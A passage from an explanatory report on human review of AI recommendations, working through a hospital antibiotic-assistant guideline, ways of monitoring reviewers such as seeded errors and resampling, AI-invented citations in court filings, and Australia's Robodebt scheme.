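| What to check | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| When to stop and escalate | Equipment only | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| What to tell the person affected | Yes | No | No | For many uses | No |
| What to record | No | No | No | Yes | If appropriate |
| Who answers for the result | The reviewer | Users in general | No | Splits duties between provider and deployer | The reviewer |
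| When to revise the guideline | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The company policies focus on having a reviewer, while the FDA focuses on what the reviewer needs to know. None of them sets a minimum time for a review. A hospital could therefore give a qualified doctor full authority and a complete description of the tool, but schedule so many reviews that the doctor approves everything without reading it.

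### Whether every recommendation needs a reviewer

The sources disagree about whether a person must review every output. Anthropic requires someone to review each high-risk recommendation before it takes effect, with a few exceptions. Oregon accepts review of a sample for repetitive, low-risk work, such as reading text from scanned documents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but does not generally require them to approve every output. OpenAI refers to "human review" without defining it or saying whether it must cover every output.

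Checking a sample of recommendations does little for people whose recommendations aren't in it. If the hospital checked 100 of its 1,000 monthly recommendations, the sample would contain about 5 of the 50 errors, and even perfect reviewers would miss the other 45. But the sample would help the hospital notice if the tool got worse. If the error rate rose from 5% to 15%, reviewers who recognised the errors would find about 15 in the sample instead of 5.

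Sampling works better when the organisation can hold back the whole batch until it has checked the sample. An office that scans 1,000 forms can check 100 of them, then check the rest if it finds too many mistakes. A hospital can't delay antibiotics for 900 patients while it checks a sample of 100.

Where the law allows, Anthropic does not require prior review of some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount does not qualify for this exception. OpenAI's policy has no such exception, and granting a benefit also affects someone's access to essential services. An office that uses both companies' models would have to follow the stricter rule or separate the work.

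The exception can save a lot of time. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations a month, 700 to grant the full benefit and 300 to refuse or reduce it. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all of them takes 250 hours, and reviewing only the 300 takes 75. A wrong grant can still hurt the applicant if the office later demands the money back, so the office could review every refusal and reduction, and a sample of the grants.

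### Vague and usable wording

Suppose this office's AI assistant recommends whether to grant, reduce or refuse housing benefit. The table gives two versions of each clause, with invented figures. With the usable version, an officer knows what to do and a manager can check whether the officer did it.

| Clause | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | "The assistant supports benefit decisions." | "Use the assistant for new claims from tenants. Do not use it for people in temporary accommodation or for fraud investigations." |
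| Who may review | "A human stays in the loop." | "An officer who has passed the error test reviews each refusal or reduction, has 15 minutes for it, and may change it without a manager's consent." |
| Required inputs | "Ensure that data is accurate." | "Do not run the assistant without a tenancy agreement and the last two months' payslips." |
| Accuracy and weak groups | "The assistant is highly accurate." | "It was wrong on 6% of 500 past claims, and on 20% of those from self-employed people." |
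| What to check | "Verify the output before use." | "Before refusing a claim, open the payslips and recalculate the monthly income." |
| When to stop and escalate | "Escalate concerns as appropriate." | "If your figure differs from the assistant's by more than 5%, ask the duty supervisor the same day." |
| What to tell the person affected | "We may use AI to improve our services." | "AI recommended refusing your claim because your income is above the limit. Officer J. Ortiz reviewed it. You can appeal until 14 May." |
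| What to record | "Keep appropriate records." | "Record the recommendation, your decision, the documents you opened and the assistant's version." |
| Who answers for the result | "Users are responsible for their use of the tool." | "The officer answers for these checks. The head of benefits answers for the assistant, the training and the time allowed." |
| When to revise the guideline | "We review this policy regularly." | "Review this guideline every March and September, and before a new version of the assistant goes live." |

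### Purpose, reviewers and inputs

An exclusion works only if the reviewer can recognise the case before reading the advice. "Do not use for patients under 18" works because the age is on the first screen, but "Do not use for complex patients" does not, since a patient may look simple until the doctor learns of an allergy. The guideline also has to say what to use instead, or doctors with no alternative will use the tool anyway. The FDA has not set a limit for urgent cases, so the hospital has to set its own. For example, the hospital might exclude any patient who needs an antibiotic within an hour and direct the doctor to the ward's existing sepsis protocol.

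The clause about reviewers has to cover qualification, time and authority together. A licensed doctor with two seconds per case cannot check the tool's advice, and a junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject it will often accept it. Qualification should require a test on cases with deliberately planted errors as well as a professional licence, since even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions.

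The clause about inputs should specify what an empty field means. If an empty allergy field counts as "unknown", the doctor has to ask about allergies. The same clause should set an age limit for data that changes quickly, such as kidney results.

### Using tested accuracy to decide what to check

A single accuracy figure shows doctors how often the tool fails but not in which kinds of cases. Suppose experts grade the assistant's advice on 400 of the hospital's past patients.

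| Patients | Tested | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function, or a penicillin recommended with an empty allergy field | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 320 | 8 | 2.5% |
| All | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The weak group had only 80 patients, so its true error rate could be from about 9% to 24%. Even so, these patients need more attention. In a month of 1,000 recommendations, they would account for about 200 of the recommendations and 30 of the 50 errors. If doctors took five minutes to review each recommendation, they would spend 33 minutes for each error they could find in this group, compared with 200 minutes among the other patients.

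The hospital could therefore require a full five-minute check for the weak group and a one-minute check of the decisive facts for everyone else. Checking would take about 30 hours a month instead of 83. A doctor who reviews 20 recommendations in a day would need about 36 minutes.

The two groups also need different rules for changing the advice. If doctors wrongly reject 2% of right recommendations, they have to catch only about 11% of the errors in the weak group to correct as many errors as they introduce, but 78% among the other patients. A rule for the short check could lower the 78% by requiring doctors who change the drug to name the fact that contradicts the recommendation. Doctors could still refuse any recommendation, but those with only a vague doubt would look for such a fact or call a specialist before switching drugs.

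Suppose the full check catches 70% of errors and has a false override rate of 2%, while the short check catches 30% and has a false override rate of 0.5%. Using each check for some patients would leave about 30 errors a month. Giving every patient the full check would leave 34 and take nearly three times as long. These rates are guesses that the hospital would have to test with seeded errors. If its assistant used Claude, the test would also help the hospital defend a one-minute check as "meaningful".

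The guideline should name the source to open as well as the fact to verify. A doctor told to "check for allergies" may look only at the same empty field that misled the assistant, so the guideline should say "open the letters or ask the patient." Oregon's list of names, dates and amounts is a good start for catching errors that appear in the text, but catching omissions requires a separate list of what the advice should contain.

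### When to stop and escalate

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation needs to know whom to call and what to do if nobody answers. Otherwise approval may be the only quick way to get the patient treated. The guideline should make "ask a specialist" a normal choice on the screen, alongside approving, changing and refusing the recommendation.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch off the whole tool, and a threshold for doing so. If the threshold is too low, chance alone will trigger it. Suppose 5 of the assistant's 50 monthly errors are severe, and doctors catch and report 40% of them, or two a month. If the errors occur at random, about four weeks a year will have two or more reports, but fewer than one week a year will have three or more. Three reports in a week is therefore a reasonable signal that something has changed. A single serious injury should be enough to suspend the tool.

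The hospital needs a plan for working without the assistant anyway, because the developer can also withdraw it. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act against customers when it learned of a violation, and may now suspend access when it suspects one.

### Telling the person affected and keeping records

Telling a patient about the AI can help catch an error if the clinician does it early enough and asks a question. The 71-year-old man has a chance to mention penicillin if the clinician says, "Software suggested this antibiotic, and I have checked it. Have you ever reacted badly to a medicine?" A notice in the admission papers that the hospital uses AI doesn't give him that chance. A notice refusing someone a loan or a benefit should give the deciding reason and a way to appeal, since the applicant may be the only person who knows that the income figure is wrong.

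The sources differ on what records to keep. The EU's Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Oregon asks for a review log only where appropriate, and in many cases accepts an existing approval, such as a signature or a closed ticket. A signature identifies who approved a decision but does not show what that person looked at, so it is a poor record for a high-stakes tool.

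Keeping records can also discourage refusals if refusing takes more writing than approving. The hospital should ask for an equally short entry either way, such as "letter of 2019: penicillin reaction" or "patient confirms no allergies". The software can record the time, its own version and the data it used. These records will later help the hospital check whether doctors follow the guideline.

### Responsibility and revision

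Anthropic and Oregon both make the reviewer responsible. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also use their terms to shift liability towards users. A named reviewer has a reason to be careful, but a doctor cannot control which records the assistant searches or how many patients they are scheduled to see.

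A fairer clause holds each person responsible for what they can control. The doctor is responsible for the checks and the prescription, and a named manager for the tool, the training and the time doctors have. If a doctor completes every check and an error still gets through, the hospital should first look for a fault in the guideline or the tool.

The guideline needs to be reviewed whenever the model or the AI company's rules change, not only on fixed dates. A new version of the model can make different errors, so the old accuracy figures and fault list may no longer apply. Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of its 2026 policy and OpenAI gave 30, so a hospital that checked the rules only twice a year could break a new one for months. Someone has to receive the notices and decide whether the guideline needs to change.

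### A one-page guideline for the hospital

The numbers below come from the hospital example. A real hospital would replace them with its own measurements and have its infection specialists and lawyers approve the text.

| Clause | Antibiotic assistant: rules for adult wards |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the assistant to choose an antibiotic and dose for adults with a suspected infection. |
| Excluded uses | Do not use it for patients who are pregnant, have a weakened immune system or need an antibiotic within one hour. Follow the sepsis protocol for urgent cases and call the infection specialist for the others. |
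| Reviewers | You may review if you can prescribe and have passed the test in the last six months (at least 7 of 10 errors caught, at most 2 of 30 right recommendations rejected). You may change or refuse any recommendation. Review at most 20 a day. The rota gives you 40 minutes for them. |
| Inputs | You need a kidney result from the last 24 hours, a weight from this admission, a current drug list and an allergy entry. An empty allergy field means "unknown". |
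| Accuracy | The assistant was wrong for 20 of 400 past patients (5%). It was wrong for 12 of 80 (15%) with poor kidney function, or with a penicillin recommended and an empty allergy field. It does not search letters from other hospitals. |
| Check for every patient (1 minute) | Compare the drug and dose with the allergy entry, the kidney result and the drug list. If you change the drug, name the fact that contradicts the recommendation. |
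| Check for the 15% group (5 minutes) | Choose a drug yourself before you see the recommendation. Then open the letters, ask the patient or family about allergies, and recalculate the dose. |
| Stop and escalate | If you cannot resolve a conflict, do not approve. Call the infection specialist. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, call the senior doctor on duty. The chief pharmacist suspends the assistant after one serious injury or three severe errors reported in a week. |
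| Tell the patient | Before the first dose, say that software suggested the drug and that you checked it. Ask about past reactions to medicines. If the patient cannot answer, ask the family. |
| Record | Choose "approved", "changed", "refused" or "asked a specialist", and enter the deciding fact in one line. The hospital keeps the entry and the assistant's log for at least 12 months. |
| Who answers | You answer for these checks and the prescription. The chief pharmacist answers for the assistant and this guideline. The medical director answers for training and for time on the rota. |
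| Revision | The chief pharmacist reviews this page every March and September, after any suspension, and within two weeks of a notice that the developer's rules will change. No new version of the assistant goes live until it has passed the 400-patient test. |

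## Checking that the guideline works in daily use

After the hospital issues its one-page guideline, it needs to find out whether doctors are catching the assistant's errors. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect because the software already counts refusals. Suppose two teams of doctors each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
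| Right recommendations overridden | 19 of 950 | 34 of 950 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Errors after review | 49 | 79 |

Under the same assumptions as the earlier break-even calculation, team A's review removes one error in total, while team B's adds 29. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two teams apart.

How often reviewers follow a tool's advice doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, the 5% of recommendations they rejected could have been all of its mistakes or none of them.

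A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it fell from 3.9% to 1% after an update, the assistant might have improved or doctors might have stopped checking, and reviewers would need other evidence to find out which.

### Reviewing a random sample again

The most direct way to find missed errors is to have a second doctor decide some of the same cases. The hospital could pick 100 of the month's 1,000 recommendations at random. At five minutes each, the second doctor would need a little over eight hours.

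The second doctor should see neither the assistant's recommendation nor the first doctor's decision, because either could influence the answer. The European Union's paper calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, which is quicker but less independent. The second doctor also has to open the letters or ask the patient instead of relying on the allergy field.

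Second doctors make mistakes too. If they marked 2% of the correct recommendations as wrong, they would add about two false errors to the five real ones in the sample, and the assistant's error rate would appear to be 7%. A specialist should therefore settle each case where the second doctor disagrees with the assistant.

A random sample measures the assistant's accuracy better than it measures how well doctors catch its errors. It would contain only about five wrong recommendations, of which team A would have caught about two and team B one or none. That difference is too small to rely on. Reviewing all 39 of each team's overrides again would take about three more hours and show a clear difference within a month. Team A would turn out to have been justified in 20 of its overrides, and team B in 5. The hospital should mix these cases with the others so that the second doctor does not know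 which ones a colleague overrode.

The European Union recommends checking more cases where the risk is high. An extra 100 cases from the patients for whom the assistant is wrong 15% of the time would contain about 15 errors instead of five. The hospital would have to report those cases separately, or the assistant would appear to have got worse.

The paper also warns that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened. If the second doctor reviews the case on the same day, a patient on an ineffective antibiotic can still switch to a better one, but even a few hours may be too late for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

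### Planting errors in live work

The hospital can measure the catch rate much faster with seeded errors than with a random sample. To see 20 real errors, second doctors would have to review about 400 recommendations, which would take 33 hours. Adding 20 seeded errors a month would give the ward's doctors less than two hours of extra work. If the hospital set the dividing line at five catches out of 20, it would classify team A and team B correctly about 95% of the time after one month, as long as the seeded errors were as hard to find as real ones.

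The European Union's paper describes a similar method that security staff already use, called Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic images of fictional threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable times. Screeners immediately learn whether they found or missed each one. The paper recommends such methods partly because people become less vigilant when errors are rare, which AHRQ calls a vigilance decrement. Seeded errors can therefore improve attention as well as measure it.

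The safest method uses an invented case, so that there is nobody to harm. This would suit a benefits office, where officers rarely meet the applicants. On a ward, doctors know their patients and would notice a stranger on the list. The hospital would have to attach the seeded error to a real patient and build in safeguards:

1. The software blocks the seeded order from reaching the pharmacy, whatever the doctor clicks.
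2. As soon as the doctor decides, the screen reveals the test and shows the assistant's real recommendation for the doctor to review.
3. The pharmacy has its own list of seeded orders and rejects any that get past the first block.
4. The hospital never seeds errors for urgent patients, and the software cancels any test that a doctor has not finished within a few minutes.
5. A named pharmacist can stop all seeding at once.

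Even with these safeguards, a seeded error could reach a patient. If doctors approved 12 of the 20 each month and the first block failed once in 1,000 times, one would get through about every seven years. The pharmacy's list would make this much rarer, but only if the same software fault could not disable both blocks. A hospital that cannot test the blocks thoroughly should use recorded cases in training sessions instead, though these are less realistic.

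Some doctors will object that their employer is deceiving them. The hospital can reduce this problem by telling them in advance that it seeds errors, without saying when, and by using the results to judge only the team. Twenty seeded errors a month among 40 doctors is only three per doctor in six months, far too few to judge any one doctor.

Seeding could also make doctors suspicious of good advice. With 20 extra errors, about 6.9% of the recommendations they see would be wrong, up from 5%. If the assistant were wrong only 1% of the time, seeding would nearly triple the error rate they see, to 2.9%. The hospital should watch the false override rate in the second doctors' results and seed fewer errors if it rises.

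A doctor who spots a real danger might also dismiss it as a test. Immediate disclosure prevents this, because any error that the screen does not identify as a test must be real.

Doctors may also learn to recognise the planted errors while still missing real ones. The best protection is to base the planted errors on real ones that second doctors have found in the random sample, and to keep changing them. If doctors catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones in the sample, the planted errors are too easy to spot.

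### Time spent on each case

The software can also record how long a recommendation stays open and which documents the doctor looks at. Under the guideline, 20 recommendations should take about 36 minutes. A doctor who approves them in four minutes has spent 12 seconds on each and cannot have made the required checks.

A longer review does not prove that a doctor checked the advice, because the screen may have stayed open while the doctor answered the telephone. Review time is also a bad target, because some doctors would leave the screen open on purpose if managers praised longer reviews.

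The right minimum review time depends on the task. The European Union's paper points out that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. Reviews can also be short for reasons outside the reviewer's control. If everyone's review times drop on evenings when two doctors are away, the hospital has a staffing problem, and reminding reviewers to be careful will not solve it.

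### Incident reports

Incident reports are a poor way to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, because they include only the errors that somebody notices and decides to report. An increase in reports may even be a good sign if staff have become more willing to write them.

Reports can reveal rare errors that a sample would miss. An error that occurs once in 10,000 recommendations would appear in a monthly sample of 100 about once every eight years. It would occur on the ward about once every ten months, and if it caused a severe reaction, a nurse would probably notice.

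Patients and applicants can report errors too. The European Union's paper recommends clear appeals and anonymous reporting, partly because a pattern of complaints can reveal that a system is failing a particular group. But many people never appeal. Suppose a benefits office refuses 300 claims, 30 people appeal and 15 win. If 10% of the other 270 refusals were wrong, appeals would have revealed only 15 of the office's 42 wrong refusals. The office could estimate how many it had missed by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

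### When to suspend the tool

The guideline already requires suspension after a serious injury or three reports of severe errors in a week. The hospital can use the random sample to detect a slower decline, by treating 11 or more errors in a month's sample of 100 as a warning. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the sample will reach that threshold in only about 1% of months. If the error rate triples to 15%, it will do so in about 90% of months. But if the rate only doubles, the hospital has a 42% chance of noticing in the first month.

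Eleven errors should prompt the hospital to check a larger sample within days and suspend the assistant if that sample confirms the problem. Suspension also carries a risk, because doctors make errors without the assistant. Suppose doctors working alone would choose the wrong drug in 10% of cases. If they catch 40% of the assistant's errors and wrongly override 2% of its right advice, they do better with the assistant until its error rate reaches about 14%, so suspending it at 8% would lead to more errors. The 14% threshold counts every error equally, so the hospital should act sooner if the new errors are unusually dangerous.

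### Why experience may not reveal a faulty tool

Monitoring would matter less if doctors could tell from their patients' outcomes when the assistant was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. For each patient, the physician saw whether an AI had classified the patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

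The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment the drug helped both groups equally, and in the second it helped nobody. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
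| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The first experiment shows how a false label can appear true. On average, physicians gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, they would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The difference arose only because they had treated more of the first group. To discover the error, they had to compare only the treated patients in each group, about 70% of whom recovered in both.

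In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients in each group would recover with or without the drug. But physicians left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few cases from which to learn that the drug was useless.

In the first experiment, the researchers also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable this AI seemed. Neither had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug, so a hospital could not find the physicians at risk by asking who trusts AI most.

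Vinas and colleagues did not include a group that saw labels from a human expert or a group that saw no labels. In their earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers did not attribute to AI, so the problem may be trust in classifications generally. People also tend to believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested, so it may have been reasonable for them to trust it at first. Their ratings after 60 patients are harder to justify.

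Real doctors know more about their patients, but they get slower and less certain feedback. A patient may recover on the wrong antibiotic or get worse on the right one. Second doctors reviewing a random sample of cases can make comparisons that an individual doctor on the ward probably won't.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had to check their citations long before they had language models. Under Rule 11 of Delaware's Court of Chancery, as in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had broken the federal rule by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state has since changed its court rules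 to require filers to verify that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The change mostly makes lawyers' existing duty explicit.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US cases, and lawyers for 587.

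A Delaware case shows how an error can get past both a rule and training. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the AI subcommittee of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Lori Will (2026) describes what happened after the brief reached the court.

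| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before filing | A junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations; the signing lawyer does not personally verify them |
| 22 January 2026 | The firm files the brief |
| 27 January | The other side reports fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal claims |
| 28 January | The lawyer admits using AI without checking the citations, and files a correction that removes quotation marks but keeps inaccurate descriptions of the cases |
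| 29 January | The lawyer insists that the authorities are real and complains that the other side should have raised the errors privately |
| 2 February | The judge decides the underlying dispute in favour of the lawyer's clients, but leaves the question of the AI errors open |
| 1 July | The judge orders the lawyer and the firm to explain why they should not face sanctions |
| 13 November | The judge orders the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and spares the firm |

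Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that the lawyer and the firm apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions.

The correction failed because nobody had compared the argument with the decisions it cited. For example, the new version still cited the Perconti case for a claim about the financial interests of company managers. Will found no such idea in that decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

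The firm's policy required a review, but neither the policy nor the training ensured that the person signing had read the cited passages. In July the judge asked who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used and whether their corrections had reached the final version. A short record made at the time would have answered most of these questions. A firm could also pick ten AI-assisted filings a month and have a lawyer who had not worked on them look up every cited passage.

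In this case the other side did the checking and found the errors within five days. Patients on a ward have no opposing lawyer to check the assistant's advice, so the hospital has to arrange an independent check.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

US courts have fined lawyers for invented citations since at least June 2023, when a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in Mata v. Avianca. Vaquill's count of US invented-citation decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported about 712 decisions worldwide after a surge in 2025, roughly a third of the worldwide total in October 2026.

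Sanctions have therefore not stopped the growth, but they may have slowed it. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If that number tripled while the number with invented citations doubled, lawyers would be making fewer such errors per AI-assisted filing. Judges and opponents also look for invented citations more often, and the database includes warnings as well as penalties. Finding out whether lawyers are getting more careful would require checking random samples of filings from different years.

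The penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to change much. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries that listed an amount of money, the median was $3,000. But the largest was over $110,000, and some lawyers have lost the right to practise before a court for months.

The problem has also persisted despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. Nor are the inventions limited to citations. ChatGPT made up police testimony in one appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer could check every citation in such a brief and still miss the invented testimony unless they also checked the trial record.

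### Approving notices in bulk

At least two people had checked the brief in the Delaware case, but many reviewers in Australia's Robodebt scheme barely checked at all. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and produced debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the European Union's paper, investigations found that many staff processed them without a proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

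In 2020 the Australian government announced it would refund about A$720 million, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm. The refunds helped people who had paid, but by then the notices had been going out for years.

Robodebt did not depend on modern AI, and its staff could in theory override the system. A benefits office with a better tool could repeat the failure by setting the wrong target. If its guideline allows 15 minutes for each refusal, an officer can review 32 in an eight-hour day. A target of 60 a day would leave eight minutes for each, so the officer would have to break the guideline or miss the target. Managers usually see the target figures every week but may never find out about a skipped check.

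Reviewers also respond to what their employer seems to want. The European Union's paper describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Before blaming officers who approve everything, a benefits office should find out whether officers who often refused have suffered for it.

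### Who gets the blame

AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" for an AI tool's output. When an error gets through, the clinician is also the easiest person to blame. The European Union's paper warns organisations against treating human oversight as a fallback for system failures and reviewers as scapegoats. It compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide bad training, confusing controls or pressure from the airline. It also cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver.

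If a controller misses a critical alert, the paper proposes that investigators ask why the system let so many alerts build up and why the procedures did not help the controller act in time, instead of asking why the controller failed to stop the problem.

This need not conflict with the Delaware judge's view that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, whether to a paralegal or to an AI. The lawyer in that case chose the tool, could have opened the cited decisions, and decided when the brief was ready. A ward doctor with four minutes to review 20 recommendations has much less control. The Delaware court also treated the firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances that excused it from joint responsibility. That rewards firms for preparing their staff, but it could also encourage them to write a policy without checking whether anyone follows it.

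Monitoring data can help an organisation decide whether a person is at fault. Suppose a doctor approves amoxicillin for a patient whose allergy appears only in a letter. The hospital has a reason to hold the doctor responsible if nearly all of the doctor's colleagues catch a similar seeded error and the log shows that this doctor had enough time but never opened the letters. If most colleagues miss the seeded error, punishing one doctor will not protect future patients.

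People who skip required checks should face consequences, or the guideline will have little effect. But punishing people for every missed error would discourage them from reporting the errors they find. Courts have begun to make a similar distinction. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more open.

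The hospital also has to correct the faults its monitoring finds. If second doctors keep finding allergies in letters that the assistant never searched, the hospital could remind doctors every month to open the letters, but getting the developer to make the assistant search them would protect more patients, including those whose doctor is tired or in a hurry.
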